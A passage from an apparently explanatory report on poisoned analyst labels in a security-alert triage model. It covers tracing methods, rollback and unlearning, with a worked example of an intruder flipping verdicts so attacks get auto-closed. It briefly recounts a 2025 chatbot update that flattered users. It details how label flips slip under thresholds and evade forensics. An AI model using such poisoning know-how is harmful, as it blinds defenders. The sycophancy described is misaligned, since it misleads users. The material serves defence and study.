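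Deleting the false verdicts also stops working as a test after a week. When the model retrains at the end of week 31, the window holds 125 verdicts on the pattern, five of them attack verdicts. Without the 20 changed verdicts, the estimate would be 5/105, or 4.76%, and the model would still close the alert. By week 36 the estimate would be 0/80, because deletion can't supply the new attack verdicts that the feedback loop has kept out of the window. Changing the 20 labels back to "attack" would give 20% in any of these weeks. An investigator should therefore examine both the first model that made the error and the current one, and should test correcting the labels as well as deleting the verdicts.

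### Leave-one-out, influence functions and TracIn

Leave-one-out retraining answers the investigator's question directly:

score(i) = L(z, θ₋ᵢ) − L(z, θ)

Here z is the wrongly closed alert with the model's label, "harmless", and L is the loss. The trained model's parameters are θ, and those of a model trained without example i are θ₋ᵢ. A positive score means the example supported the wrong answer. To compute the scores, the SOC needs only its old training data and settings, but retraining once for each of the 52,000 labels would take 36 days at a minute per run. The scores are also noisy for neural networks, because two training runs on identical data can differ by more than the effect of one example.

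Influence functions estimate the same quantity without retraining. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, give Koh and Liang's 2017 version as

score(i) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ)

where n is the number of training examples and zᵢ is example i with its label. The gradient ∇L lists how much the loss would change with a small increase in each parameter, and ᵀ means that the two lists are multiplied together and summed. H, the Hessian, is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around θ. The right-hand part of the formula estimates how the parameters would shift if example i disappeared, and the left-hand gradient converts that shift into a change in the loss on z.

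This approximation works well for the counting model. It predicts that removing one changed verdict would raise the estimate by 0.0355 percentage points, and the true figure is 0.0358. Adding up 20 such effects gives an estimate of 5.33%, close to the correct 5.45%. However, calculating the group's effect from the scores requires already knowing which 20 verdicts to include.

The derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which is generally untrue of neural networks. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) used influence functions to trace a backdoor in a classifier of small photographs, and precision and recall were both below 69%. On a dataset of 1.3 million larger images, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

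TracIn follows the training process instead of examining only its end point. During training, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at chosen moments. The version that uses only these checkpoints computes

score(i) = Σₜ (ηₜ/b) ∇L(zᵢ, θₜ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θₜ)

where θₜ are the parameters at checkpoint t, ηₜ is the learning rate (the size of the training steps at that point), and b is the number of examples in each step. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step that improved the model's fit to example i also made it more confident in the wrong answer on z. With ten checkpoints, the SOC would compute 520,000 gradients for its window, which is roughly the work of training on the data ten more times. TracIn can miss an effect that appears and fades between two checkpoints. It also adds up effects from early in training that later steps may have reversed.

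### Datamodels and TRAK

Datamodels, which Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced in 2022, learn the effect of training examples from many retrainings. Engineers train models on random subsets of the data, record each model's output on the alert z, and fit a linear formula:

predicted output = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢ × (1 if example i was in the subset, otherwise 0)

The weight wᵢ is the influence score of example i, and the predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of its weights. Estimating the weights takes an enormous amount of computation. Ilyas and colleagues trained hundreds of thousands of models on CIFAR-10 photographs. A random half of the SOC's window would leave out all 20 changed verdicts about once in a million tries, so even a very large experiment would rarely include a model trained without any of them. The linear formula would have to extrapolate to predict how such a model would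 behave.

TRAK, published by Park, Georgiev and colleagues in 2023, approximates these results with only a handful of trained models. For each model it computes

score(i) = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(zᵢ) × (1 − pᵢ)

and then averages over the models. φ(z) is the gradient of the model's output on z, compressed by a random projection into a much shorter list of numbers. Φ is a table of these lists for all the training examples, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label of example i. The formula replaces the neural network with a simpler linear model around its final parameters, so it becomes less reliable where that replacement fits badly.

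| Method | Work needed | What to keep from training |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One training run per example | Data and settings |
| Influence functions | One gradient per example, plus the inverse of H | Data and final model |
| TracIn | One gradient per example at each checkpoint | Data, checkpoints and learning rates |
| Datamodels | Thousands of training runs or more | Data and settings |
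| TRAK | A few training runs and one gradient per example for each | Data, settings and the trained models |

### Boosted trees

The gradient methods don't apply directly to boosted trees such as AACT's, because a small change in the data either leaves a tree's split unchanged or makes it jump. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd adapted TracIn for such models in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2023). Their method, BoostIn, goes through the trees in the order training added them. In each tree, a training example can affect the prediction for an alert only if both fall in the same leaf, because the example helped set that leaf's value. BoostIn adds up these contributions across the trees.

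On 22 datasets, BoostIn performed at least as well as earlier methods and ran about 10,000 times faster. In the same tests, leave-one-out retraining, which tests examples one at a time, consistently identified the most influential single example but was poor at finding the most influential set.

BoostIn assumes that the splits stay the same when an example is removed. This assumption is most doubtful for rare alert patterns, where a few labels can change a split. In AACT, past verdicts also affect scores through the investigated shares, so an investigator who removes a verdict from the training set but leaves the stored shares unchanged will miss part of its effect.

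### The clustering loop of Poison Forensics

Shan and colleagues designed their method around groups, because a poisoning attack usually needs many examples and each contributes little. The method starts with the whole training set under suspicion and repeatedly discards the part that looks innocent:

1. Describe each training example by a gradient for the model's last layer. The gradient shows how the parameters would have to change for the model to give every class the same probability on that example, as if it had learned nothing from it.
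2. Divide the examples still under suspicion into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. For each cluster, fine-tune a copy of the model so that it gives equal probabilities on that cluster but still fits the rest of the training data.
4. Give the copy the input that the original model got wrong. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer, discard the cluster as innocent and return to step 2 with the other one. Stop when no further cluster can be discarded.

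Step 3 is a quick, approximate form of unlearning. In one test on photographs, the original model's average loss on the wrong answer was 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%. After the researchers unlearned a clean cluster, the loss was 0.02, or about 98%. After they unlearned a poisoned cluster, it was 6.91, or about 0.1%. An earlier system, KARMA, combines tracing with repairing the model.

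Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, the method's precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) ranged from 98.4% to 99.8%, and its recall (the share of poisoned examples it flagged) ranged from 96.8% to 99.9%. One test used Severi and colleagues' malware backdoor on a training set of 600,000 Windows files. Precision was 99.2%, recall was 98.2%, and the search took 58 minutes. Spectral signatures, a check that had also failed on a botnet detector, had a precision of 2.1% and a recall of 15.1% on the same attack.

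Some of the poisoned examples the method missed were nearly harmless. In a face-recognition test, removing the missed examples lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08%, while removing the same number of poisoned examples at random lowered it by 1.02%.

These results carry over poorly to the intruder's method. Every tested attack that changed labels also added a trigger to the examples, and by default those attacks poisoned 10% of the training data, compared with 0.04% in the invented window. The gradient in step 1 depends on an example's features but not on its recorded label, so the tracing method places two alerts with the same features at the same point even if an intruder changed the label of only one.

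Attackers who knew about the method could not evade it without weakening their own attack. Shan and colleagues write that the best countermeasure lowered precision and recall by less than 4%, but in their detailed results precision fell further, from 99.8% to 94.1%, when the attacker added 10,000 harmless images to blur the clusters. This also reduced the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 21%.

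Poison Forensics can also help decide whether bad training data caused an error. If the error is an ordinary one, unlearning either of the first two clusters should disturb the wrong answer, so the method can't discard either and stops. It produced no false positives on 100 ordinary errors from each of five datasets. An honest analyst who repeatedly misread one kind of attack would probably leave a cluster much like poison, so a positive result suggests that bad labels caused the error but doesn't show that anyone meant harm.

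### Examples the model has learned too well

Hammoudeh and Lowd found that influence functions, TracIn and several related methods give low scores to training examples that the model has learned thoroughly, which often include successful poison. This flaw arises because an example's gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident in its label.

The counting model has the same imbalance. It gives the pattern a 95.4% chance of being harmless, so a "harmless" label differs little from its prediction. Removing one such label moves the estimate by 0.036 percentage points, while removing one of the six remaining attack labels moves it by 0.74 points, about 20 times as much. An investigator who ranked verdicts by the size of their effect would start with the six attack labels, which the intruder left alone. TRAK's factor of 1 − pᵢ reduces the scores of well-learned examples in the same way.

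To demonstrate the problem, Hammoudeh and Lowd trained a model to separate photographs of frogs from a mixed class of aeroplanes and handwritten zeros. The training set had 10,000 photographs and 150 zeros. When the model classified a new handwritten zero, those 150 were the obvious explanation for its answer, but the existing methods consistently failed to rank them as highly influential.

Their remedy, called renormalisation, is to divide by the size of the gradients and keep only their direction. Applied to TracIn, it gives gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

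score(i) = Σₜ ηₜ × [∇L(zᵢ, θₜ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θₜ)] / [‖∇L(zᵢ, θₜ)‖ × ‖∇L(z, θₜ)‖]

The bars ‖ ‖ denote a gradient's length, so the fraction ranges from −1 for gradients in opposite directions to 1 for gradients in the same direction. In the handwritten-digit test, renormalisation raised the AUPRC of existing methods by up to 25 times. On poisoned data, GAS often found every malicious example without flagging any clean ones.

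A SOC may not know which closed alert was an attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd also use GAS to search for the targets, by looking for inputs with an unusual number of highly influential training examples. A poisoned prediction depends strongly on a small group of examples, unlike most predictions, which depend weakly on many. Rare but harmless alerts might also depend strongly on a few past verdicts, so this search would probably raise false alarms in a SOC.

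### Scoring contributors instead of examples

*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) scores each contributor to the training data. It is designed for organisations that train one model together without showing each other their data, but the same calculation could apply to analysts' accounts. UTrace computes a GAS score for every example and averages each contributor's k highest scores. A few bad examples among thousands of honest ones would barely change an average over all the examples, but too small a k might miss the poison. On small photographs, k = 32 worked well for several attacks.

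To avoid keeping everyone's data, the system stores gradients from the last layer or two at each checkpoint and compresses them by random projection. For the hypothetical window, ten checkpoints with 500 numbers per gradient would need about one gigabyte. Engineers must choose the checkpoints before anyone knows what the attack is, and evenly spaced checkpoints may miss the period when the model learned it.

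In one of Rose and colleagues' tests, the attacker supplied mislabelled examples from one narrow group of images, which is close to the intruder's method. Between one and four of the ten data owners were malicious. The comparison method, like an earlier system called Camel, unlearns one owner's data at a time and checks whether the error disappears. The table shows the share of malicious owners that each method identified, with thresholds set to make false accusations very rare.

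| Malicious owners | UTrace | Unlearning one owner at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 92% |
| 2 | 63% | 55% |
| 3 | 47% | 20% |
| 4 | 24% | 2% |

Unlearning was better when one owner held all the poisoned examples, but it fails when they are split among several owners, because the remaining owners' examples still cause the error. The same thing would happen if the intruder had stolen four accounts and changed five verdicts from each. Deleting any one account's changes would give an estimate of 6/125, or 4.8%, and the model would still close the alert. GAS avoids this because it compares each example directly with the error, whatever else is in the training set.

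Rose and colleagues' figures for accusations understate how useful UTrace's ranking is. Even with four malicious owners, UTrace almost always ranked them at the top, although most of their scores fell below the threshold for an accusation. For a SOC that only needs to decide whose changes to review first, the order matters more than the threshold.

UTrace identified 98.4% of the malicious owners in tests using Severi and colleagues' malware backdoor, compared with 5.9% for unlearning. In tests using a subtle attack on photographs that left every label correct, it identified half of the malicious owners when each test had one, and none when each had four.

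The owners in these tests had similar mixtures of data, but analysts often specialise. Someone who handles most alerts of one kind will have many verdicts that support closing them, and that person's account may score high only because of how shifts were scheduled.

### When most labels are harmless

Poison Forensics and GAS both wrongly flag far more clean examples when one class is much larger than the others. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested both methods on 20,431 photographs in classes of very unequal size. The attacker put a trigger into 10% of the training images and labeled them as one of the larger classes.

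| Method | Clean examples wrongly accused | Poisoned examples missed |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Forensics | 18.9% | 0% |
| GAS with a clustering step | 19.1% | 0% |
| FLForensics | 0.8% | 0.5% |

At these rates, about 37% of the examples that Poison Forensics flagged were poisoned, compared with about 93% for FLForensics, the method Jia and colleagues propose. GAS produces scores without a cut-off, so part of its poor result may come from the clustering step Jia and colleagues added.

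The older methods have trouble because any example from a large class makes the model slightly more likely to predict that class. A correctly labeled example can therefore appear to support the wrong answer. In a SOC, nearly all verdicts are "harmless", and the error under investigation is also a "harmless" verdict. If the 18.9% rate held in the hypothetical window, Poison Forensics would flag about 9,800 correct verdicts along with the 20 false ones. Even at 0.8%, investigators would have to check about 420.

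FLForensics reduces the problem with a second score. It measures each example's influence on the wrong answer and on a different input with the same label. An honest example from the large class supports both answers, but a poisoned example mainly supports the wrong answer, so the method looks for examples whose second score is low compared with the first. The second input can be random noise, although a real example gave slightly better results here. With a real example, the method wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean examples and missed no poisoned ones.

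For a triage model, the second input could be a harmless alert that the model correctly closed. This should clear most verdicts on unrelated patterns, because they support both closures equally. It would not clear the 104 honest verdicts on the intruder's pattern, because the counting model can't distinguish them from the 20 false ones. Jia and colleagues designed the method for federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model on their own data. They tested it on classes of unequal size using only one dataset, of photographs, and even the smallest classes in that test were much more common than attacks are among alerts.

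### Matching text and causal influence in language models

Searching for training text that resembles a language model's output is fast, but it doesn't establish what caused the output. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, usually takes seconds to search trillions of tokens of training text for passages that match part of an answer word for word. Its developers warn users not to treat a match as a cause.

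Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues compared finding the passages that influence a model's answer with finding those that state the relevant fact in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025). They computed gradient-based scores for a model with 8 billion parameters and a training corpus of 160 billion tokens. To measure a passage's influence, they trained the model on it for one more step and recorded how much more likely the answer became. The gradient scores were best at finding influential passages, while BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Some influential passages only strengthened a general tendency, such as giving a common name in answer to a certain kind of question. The influential passages and the passages stating the fact became more alike as models grew and trained on more text.

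An extra training step measures the effect of showing the model a passage again, but the investigator wants to know what the model would have done if it had never seen the passage. These can differ when the training data contains many similar examples, as it does after a group of labels has been flipped.

A text search for "Alice" in the training data of Karlsen and Eilertsen's poisoned triage models would have returned the 100 false labels, but it would not have shown whether the models had learned to dismiss only her alerts or every attack. To find out, an investigator could retrain a model without the 100 labels and test it on attacks against several users. A SOC can do this for its own fine-tuning data. If it rents a model from another company, it usually has neither the pretraining text nor the gradients, so it can't trace an error to pretraining.

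Tracing is much easier for an agent that retrieves past alerts from a memory, provided the SOC logs what the agent retrieved. If the agent saw five past alerts, there are only 32 combinations. The investigator can rerun the agent with each combination, several times to allow for random variation, and see which past alerts change the verdict. This tests groups of alerts as well as single ones and requires no training.

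### From suspect labels to one account

Training data alone can't show who supplied a false label. Shan and colleagues point out that investigators need reliable records of where each example came from, and they regard keeping such records safe from tampering as an open problem. For analysts' verdicts, each label needs a record with at least six fields, and a change should add a new entry without overwriting the old one. In the invented example, the entry for one of the changed verdicts might look like this:

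| Field | Entry | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Analyst 7 | Which other labels the account changed |
| Time | End of week 30, 23:14 | Which session the change belongs to and which model first trained on it |
| Earlier value | "Attack", recorded by Analyst 3 in week 18 | What to restore, and whose judgment the change overruled |
| Tool | Editing page of the label store | Whether the label came from normal triage, a bulk action, a script or an agent |
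| Alert rule | The rule that raises this pattern | Which other labels concern the same kind of event |
| Evidence seen | None opened | Whether anybody looked at the alert again before changing it |

The evidence field should also state whether the analyst had already seen a suggestion from the triage model.

Tracing has left the investigator with 124 suspect labels, all "harmless" and all on one pattern. Grouping them by alert rule doesn't help, because they all come from the same rule. Grouping them by the account that first recorded a verdict spreads them across everyone who worked on the pattern. Only sorting by the latest change reveals that one account changed 20 of the labels in a single session, without opening any evidence. The other 104 have never changed. If colleagues normally correct 1% of verdicts, the investigator would expect one or two changed labels among the 124.

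To test the suspicion, the investigator restores the earlier values of the 20 labels and retrains the model from the end of week 30. The estimate returns to 26/130, or 20%, and the alert goes to an analyst. Deleting the 20 labels instead would be weaker evidence, since deleting any 20 of the 124 would give the same 5.45%. A second analyst can then reinvestigate a few of the alerts to confirm that they were attacks. The investigator should also review everything else the account changed in that session, because the intruder may have hidden other attacks.

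This method works less well against an insider who records false verdicts during normal triage. Those labels don't replace an earlier value or come from a suspicious session, and the insider may have been on duty for most alerts of that kind. The investigator could compare how often different analysts recorded "attack" on the same pattern, but one attack a week would give few verdicts to compare. The saved evidence matters most in this case because another analyst can use it to judge the alerts again.

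Even a clear match identifies only an account, not the person who used it. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could arrange an error so that tracing it implicates an innocent party, and they recommend that a person confirm the findings before anyone acts on them. In the invented example, the intruder had taken over Analyst 7's account, so the analyst is another victim. Sign-in records could show whether the session came from the analyst's usual computer.

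## Putting an earlier model back into service

In the invented example, the SOC finds the 20 changed verdicts at the end of week 34, shortly before the weekly retraining. The investigator knows which labels are false, but the model in service still closes every alert with the intruder's pattern. The quickest remedy is usually to roll back to a snapshot, a stored earlier version of the model. This works only if the SOC stored what it needed weeks earlier, and it doesn't reopen the alerts that the bad model has already closed.

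### What a snapshot contains

Restoring a triage model takes more than its weights, because its decisions also depend on a threshold, the code that prepares its inputs and, in some designs, recent verdicts.

| Part of the snapshot | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Weights, trees or written rules | Engineers have nothing to restore |
| Training data, with the labels as they stood at the time | Nobody can check the old model for bad labels or rebuild it |
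| Code for training and for preparing inputs | The old model may receive inputs in a form it never trained on |
| Settings, such as the length of the training window | Retraining on the same data gives a different model |
| Threshold | The model closes too many alerts or too few |
| Running counts or agent memory | Bad verdicts can still affect new alerts |
| Test results | Engineers can't confirm that the restored model behaves as before |

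Engineers restoring an old AACT classifier can easily forget its running counts of recent decisions. If false verdicts stayed in those counts, similar alerts would continue to get low scores. Restoring the old counts as well would leave them out of date, so engineers should recalculate them from corrected verdicts. For a language-model agent, the snapshot also has to specify the exact version of the underlying model. If the supplier has withdrawn that version, the old instructions may produce different verdicts with a replacement.

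A SOC also needs to keep enough snapshots to include a clean one. If it kept only the last four, from weeks 30 to 33, all of them would have been trained on the false verdicts. The newest clean snapshot, from the end of week 29, is the fifth most recent. If the SOC found the change only at the end of week 56, it would need 27.

An intruder who can edit the label store may be able to edit the snapshots too. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies published in April 2024, recommends backup storage that prevents anyone from changing stored objects, especially logs.

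### The rollback, step by step

1. **Contain the damage.** The SOC locks Analyst 7's account, stops the retraining and adds a rule that sends every alert with the pattern to an analyst. The rule costs five reviews a week. Switching off all automatic closing would be safer if nobody knew what else the intruder had changed, but it would be expensive. AACT removes 61% of alerts from the queue, so without it analysts would have about two and a half times as many.
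2. **Date the first bad label.** The false labels belong to alerts from weeks 11 to 30, but the intruder changed them all at the end of week 30. Models trained before then learned from the correct labels. An investigator who went by the dates of the alerts would choose the week-10 snapshot and give up another 38,000 verdicts for no reason.
3. **Choose a snapshot.** The week-29 snapshot is the latest clean one. It has not seen about 10,000 verdicts from weeks 30 to 34.
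4. **Test it.** Engineers check that the old model reproduces its stored test results. They then run it on the alerts with the pattern that the bad models closed, all of which it should send to an analyst. They also try it on other recent alerts, in case the format has changed since week 29.
5. **Restore it.** The model goes back into service with its own threshold and code, and with corrected counts.
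6. **Repair the label store.** The SOC changes the 20 labels back to "attack", as new entries that leave the history intact, and reviews everything else the account changed.
7. **Retrain.** Engineers train a new model on the repaired data and test it before it replaces the week-29 model.
8. **Review what the bad models decided.** The models trained at the end of weeks 30 to 33 were in service during weeks 31 to 34. They closed 20 alerts with the pattern, about four of them probably attacks. Analysts must reopen all 20. They should start as soon as step 1 is complete, because an attacker may still be active and the oldest logs may be about to expire.

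The next model depends heavily on how the SOC repairs its data. At the end of week 34 the training window covers weeks 9 to 34, and the counting model would give these estimates for the pattern:

| Repair before retraining | Verdicts on the pattern | Labelled "attack" | Estimate | New alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 2 | 1.8% | Closed |
| Delete the 20 false verdicts | 90 | 2 | 2.2% | Closed |
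| Add correct verdicts on the 20 reopened alerts | 130 | 6 | 4.6% | Closed |
| Change the 20 false verdicts back | 110 | 22 | 20% | Sent to an analyst |
| Change them back and add the reopened alerts | 130 | 26 | 20% | Sent to an analyst |

Without a repair, the next retraining brings the fault back. Postponing the retraining helps only slowly. The week-29 model sends analysts five alerts with the pattern each week, and it would take six weeks of their correct verdicts to raise the estimate above 5%.

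To look for other damage, engineers can run the week-29 model on every alert that the bad models closed and reopen those it would have sent to an analyst. This check requires a log of which model version closed each alert. With the counting model, the false labels affected only the 20 alerts already known, but a model that pools similar patterns may also have made mistakes on neighbouring ones. Some differences between the models' decisions will be legitimate, because the later models learned from verdicts that the week-29 model was not trained on.

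### An old clean model or a newer suspect one

The 10,000 verdicts that the week-29 model was not trained on are about a fifth of a full training window. Google's reverse-shell detector missed ten more attacks over a year without retraining than with it, which gives a rough idea of the harm an out-of-date model can do. A five-week gap should do much less harm, but Momeni and colleagues did not measure a gap that short.

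If the old model sends unfamiliar patterns to an analyst, attack types that first appeared after week 29 create extra work but don't go unnoticed. A pattern that was harmless until week 29 but that attackers have used since is more dangerous, because the old model would continue to close alerts that match it. A newer model would do better only if enough of those alerts had reached analysts, for instance through a sample like AACT's.

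The choice gets harder when the date of the first bad label is uncertain. Suppose sign-in records suggest the intruder had the account from week 27. The safest snapshot would be the one from week 26, which lacks 16,000 later verdicts. The SOC could instead keep the week-29 model and check every label the account recorded or changed in weeks 27 to 29. This may take less time than repairing the effects of an older model.

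Another option is to run the old and new models together and close an alert only if both would close it. The old model then protects against the false labels, while the new one applies what it learned from later verdicts. If each model sends 40% of alerts to analysts and the models disagree on 2% of alerts, analysts receive 41%. The SOC can use this arrangement as a stopgap while it repairs its labels. It can then retrain to get a model that is both clean and current, so the dilemma lasts longest where checking labels or training takes weeks.

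### Three withdrawn updates

No company appears to have published an account of rolling back a triage model because of poisoned verdicts. Three reversals of other software are well documented, and only the first involved a model that learned from people's judgments.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery.

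The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation. This quickly reduced the problem. OpenAI started the full rollback on Monday and needed about 24 hours to complete it without causing new faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the earlier version back before paying users did.

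OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. The user trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal the model had been trained on. Testing a SOC's triage model only on new verdicts from the same analysts is similarly poorly suited to finding errors the model learned from them. The rollback could not undo advice that people had already received.

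On 13 January 2023, a faulty detection rule in Microsoft's Defender security software mistook harmless files for threats and deleted them, mainly shortcuts in Windows start menus and taskbars. The fault did not involve poisoning. It began at 08:51 UTC, according to the status page of the reseller AppRiver (2023). According to Neowin's *Microsoft reminds all it's Friday the 13th as Defender deletes shortcuts* (2023), Microsoft announced that it had reverted the rule about an hour after it first publicly confirmed the problem.

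The corrected update did not bring the shortcuts back. *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023) gives Microsoft's instructions for recreating them with a script, which worked for many of the affected applications but not all. Ten days after the fault, Microsoft was on version 5.0 of the script. It also published searches that listed the affected computers, but customers on some cheaper subscriptions didn't have the search tool and had to run a script on each machine.

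Microsoft had earlier advised customers to switch the rule to audit mode, which records matches but blocks nothing. A SOC could contain a suspect triage model in the same way, by letting it suggest closures without carrying them out.

CrowdStrike, another security company, withdrew its update faster but took longer to recover. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company released a faulty configuration file for its Windows software at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and reverted it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. By then the file had crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

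Reverting the file protected computers that came online later, but it did not by itself repair those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the company's Windows sensors (the software on customers' machines) were back online on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July. The number of sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the 99% figure doesn't show whether any machines were still down because of the crash.

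CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file made the software look for a 21st input value when it had only 20, a cause unrelated to the company's AI models. Earlier tests and updates had accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software had never needed to read it. The company had trusted the new file partly because previous ones had worked.

The good and bad files also shared a name. On the day of the crash, CrowdStrike told customers in its alert *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) to distinguish the files by their timestamps, 04:09 for the bad one and 05:27 or later for the good one. Each snapshot of a triage model needs a version number that nobody can confuse with another in an emergency.

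### Releasing a new model in stages

Before the crash, CrowdStrike's customers could choose to run a sensor release one or two versions behind the newest, but that choice did not cover the fast configuration updates. After the crash, CrowdStrike introduced staged release for these too. An update goes first to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups, with a waiting period at each stage, and the company rolls it back if problems appear.

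This works well for crashes, which are obvious within minutes. A wrongly closed alert gives no such signal, and a small test group may never trigger the fault. If the SOC in the example let its new model handle a random 5% of alerts for a week, the model would have a 23% chance of receiving at least one of the five alerts with the pattern. It would have a 5% chance of receiving the week's real attack, and somebody would still have to notice that the model had closed it.

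Comparing the new model with an older one on every alert would work better. Suppose each new model may close an alert only if the model from five weeks earlier would also close it, and analysts review the rest. In week 31 the new model is poisoned but the older one, from week 25, is not, so all five alerts with the pattern reach an analyst, who finds the attack. This protection ends in week 36, when the older model is the one from week 30, which was trained on the false labels, and both models close the alerts.

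The SOC therefore has five weeks to notice that its models give different verdicts on one pattern. A longer gap allows more time but leaves analysts more conflicting verdicts to handle, because the older model was trained on fewer examples of new kinds of harmless activity.

### What official guidance asks for

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends that organisations prepare for automated rollback, with a person involved as a safeguard, so they can quickly return to the last known good state. Knowing which state was good is the hard part for a SOC, since the poisoned models in the example had slightly higher overall accuracy than the clean one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) says the guidance is for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else. A SOC that trains its own model also has to establish that the old training data was sound.

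NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) gives more detailed advice on data. The agency wrote it with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The document recommends an append-only record of data changes, in which the person who makes a change signs it cryptographically. Before each training run, software should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the training and audit the whole database. It should also revalidate the model whenever new user feedback is added, and protect that feedback as carefully as other training data.

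The certificate check would probably not stop the intruder in the example, because the changes came from a valid account and could carry Analyst 7's signature. The append-only record would still preserve the 20 original verdicts, which the SOC would need to repair its labels reliably.

Two other recommendations in the guidance need care. The first is to treat abrupt, dramatic changes in a model as a sign of attack and slow ones as a sign of data drift, a gradual change in the incoming data. The intruder's change is abrupt but affects only one pattern, so the SOC would have to monitor each pattern separately. A patient attacker can also imitate drift, as Rubinstein and colleagues showed with a gradual attack on a network detector. The second is to add clean training data until it outnumbers the poison. For the counting model, this would help only if the added verdicts were on the same pattern.

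*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), is also voluntary guidance. It includes a close match for the intruder's method, called subpopulation poisoning, in which an attacker flips labels on examples that share certain features. The attacker needs little knowledge of the model, and the number of flips required grows with the size of the targeted group, not the whole dataset. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against and cite a proof that no defence can always stop the subpopulation kind. They recommend access controls, checks on the data and records of its origin. They list pruning (removing parts of the network), retraining and fine-tuning as ways to repair a model with a known backdoor.

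MITRE's ATLAS catalogue imposes no requirements, but Vassilev and colleagues draw on its VirusTotal case. They observe that attackers in the documented cases relied on models being updated continuously. This is a reason to test each retrained model as a new release.

Of these documents, only *Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act has legal force, and it covers only high-risk systems. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Closing security alerts is not in itself a listed use, so the article probably does not cover an ordinary triage model.

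For systems within its scope, the article addresses both parts of the problem in the example. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers of systems that continue to learn in service must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The article also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attempts to manipulate training data. It describes these measures as protection against "unauthorised third parties", which fits an intruder with a stolen account better than an analyst who is authorised to record verdicts but falsifies them.

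## Removing chosen examples from a trained model

Restoring the week-29 model gives up about 10,000 later verdicts, most of them probably sound, whereas unlearning aims to remove only the effect of chosen training examples. Much of the research on it concerns privacy, because laws in the European Union and elsewhere let people demand that a company delete their data. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, explain that the company must then remove the data's influence from its trained models as well as erase the records. They write the usual goal as

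U(M, D, E) ≃ A(D without E)

where M is the trained model, D the training data, E the examples to remove, A the training algorithm and U the unlearning method. The right-hand side is full retraining. Exact unlearning produces the same result with less work, usually because engineers organised the training for it in advance. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing parameters and only comes close.

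Many SOCs don't need either shortcut. Google already retrains its reverse-shell detector every day, so it could correct the labels and wait for the next run. Unlearning is more useful for models that take days to train.

### Deleting a verdict or correcting it

The privacy goal is a model that never saw the data. After a label flip, the SOC wants something else, a model trained on the same alerts with the right labels. Suppose a pattern has N verdicts, A of them originally "attack", and an intruder flips k of those to "harmless". The counting model then gives these estimates:

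after deleting the flipped verdicts: (A − k)/(N − k)

after correcting them: A/N

In the invented example, these come to 5.45% and 20% at the end of week 30. Both are above the 5% limit, but deletion only just succeeds. If the intruder had flipped 21 verdicts, deletion would have given 5/109, or 4.6%, and the model would have kept closing the alerts. Deletion falls short because removing a flipped verdict also removes the record of a real attack.

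The difference is larger when investigators find only some of the false verdicts:

| False verdicts found | Estimate if deleted | Estimate if corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.65% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 12.3% |
| 20 | 5.45% | 20% |

Correcting one verdict is enough to send the alerts back to an analyst, but the SOC would have to delete ten to get the same result. This is partly because the intruder flipped the fewest verdicts that would work. If the intruder had flipped all 26, the SOC would have to correct seven, and deleting false verdicts would not help, no matter how many it deleted.

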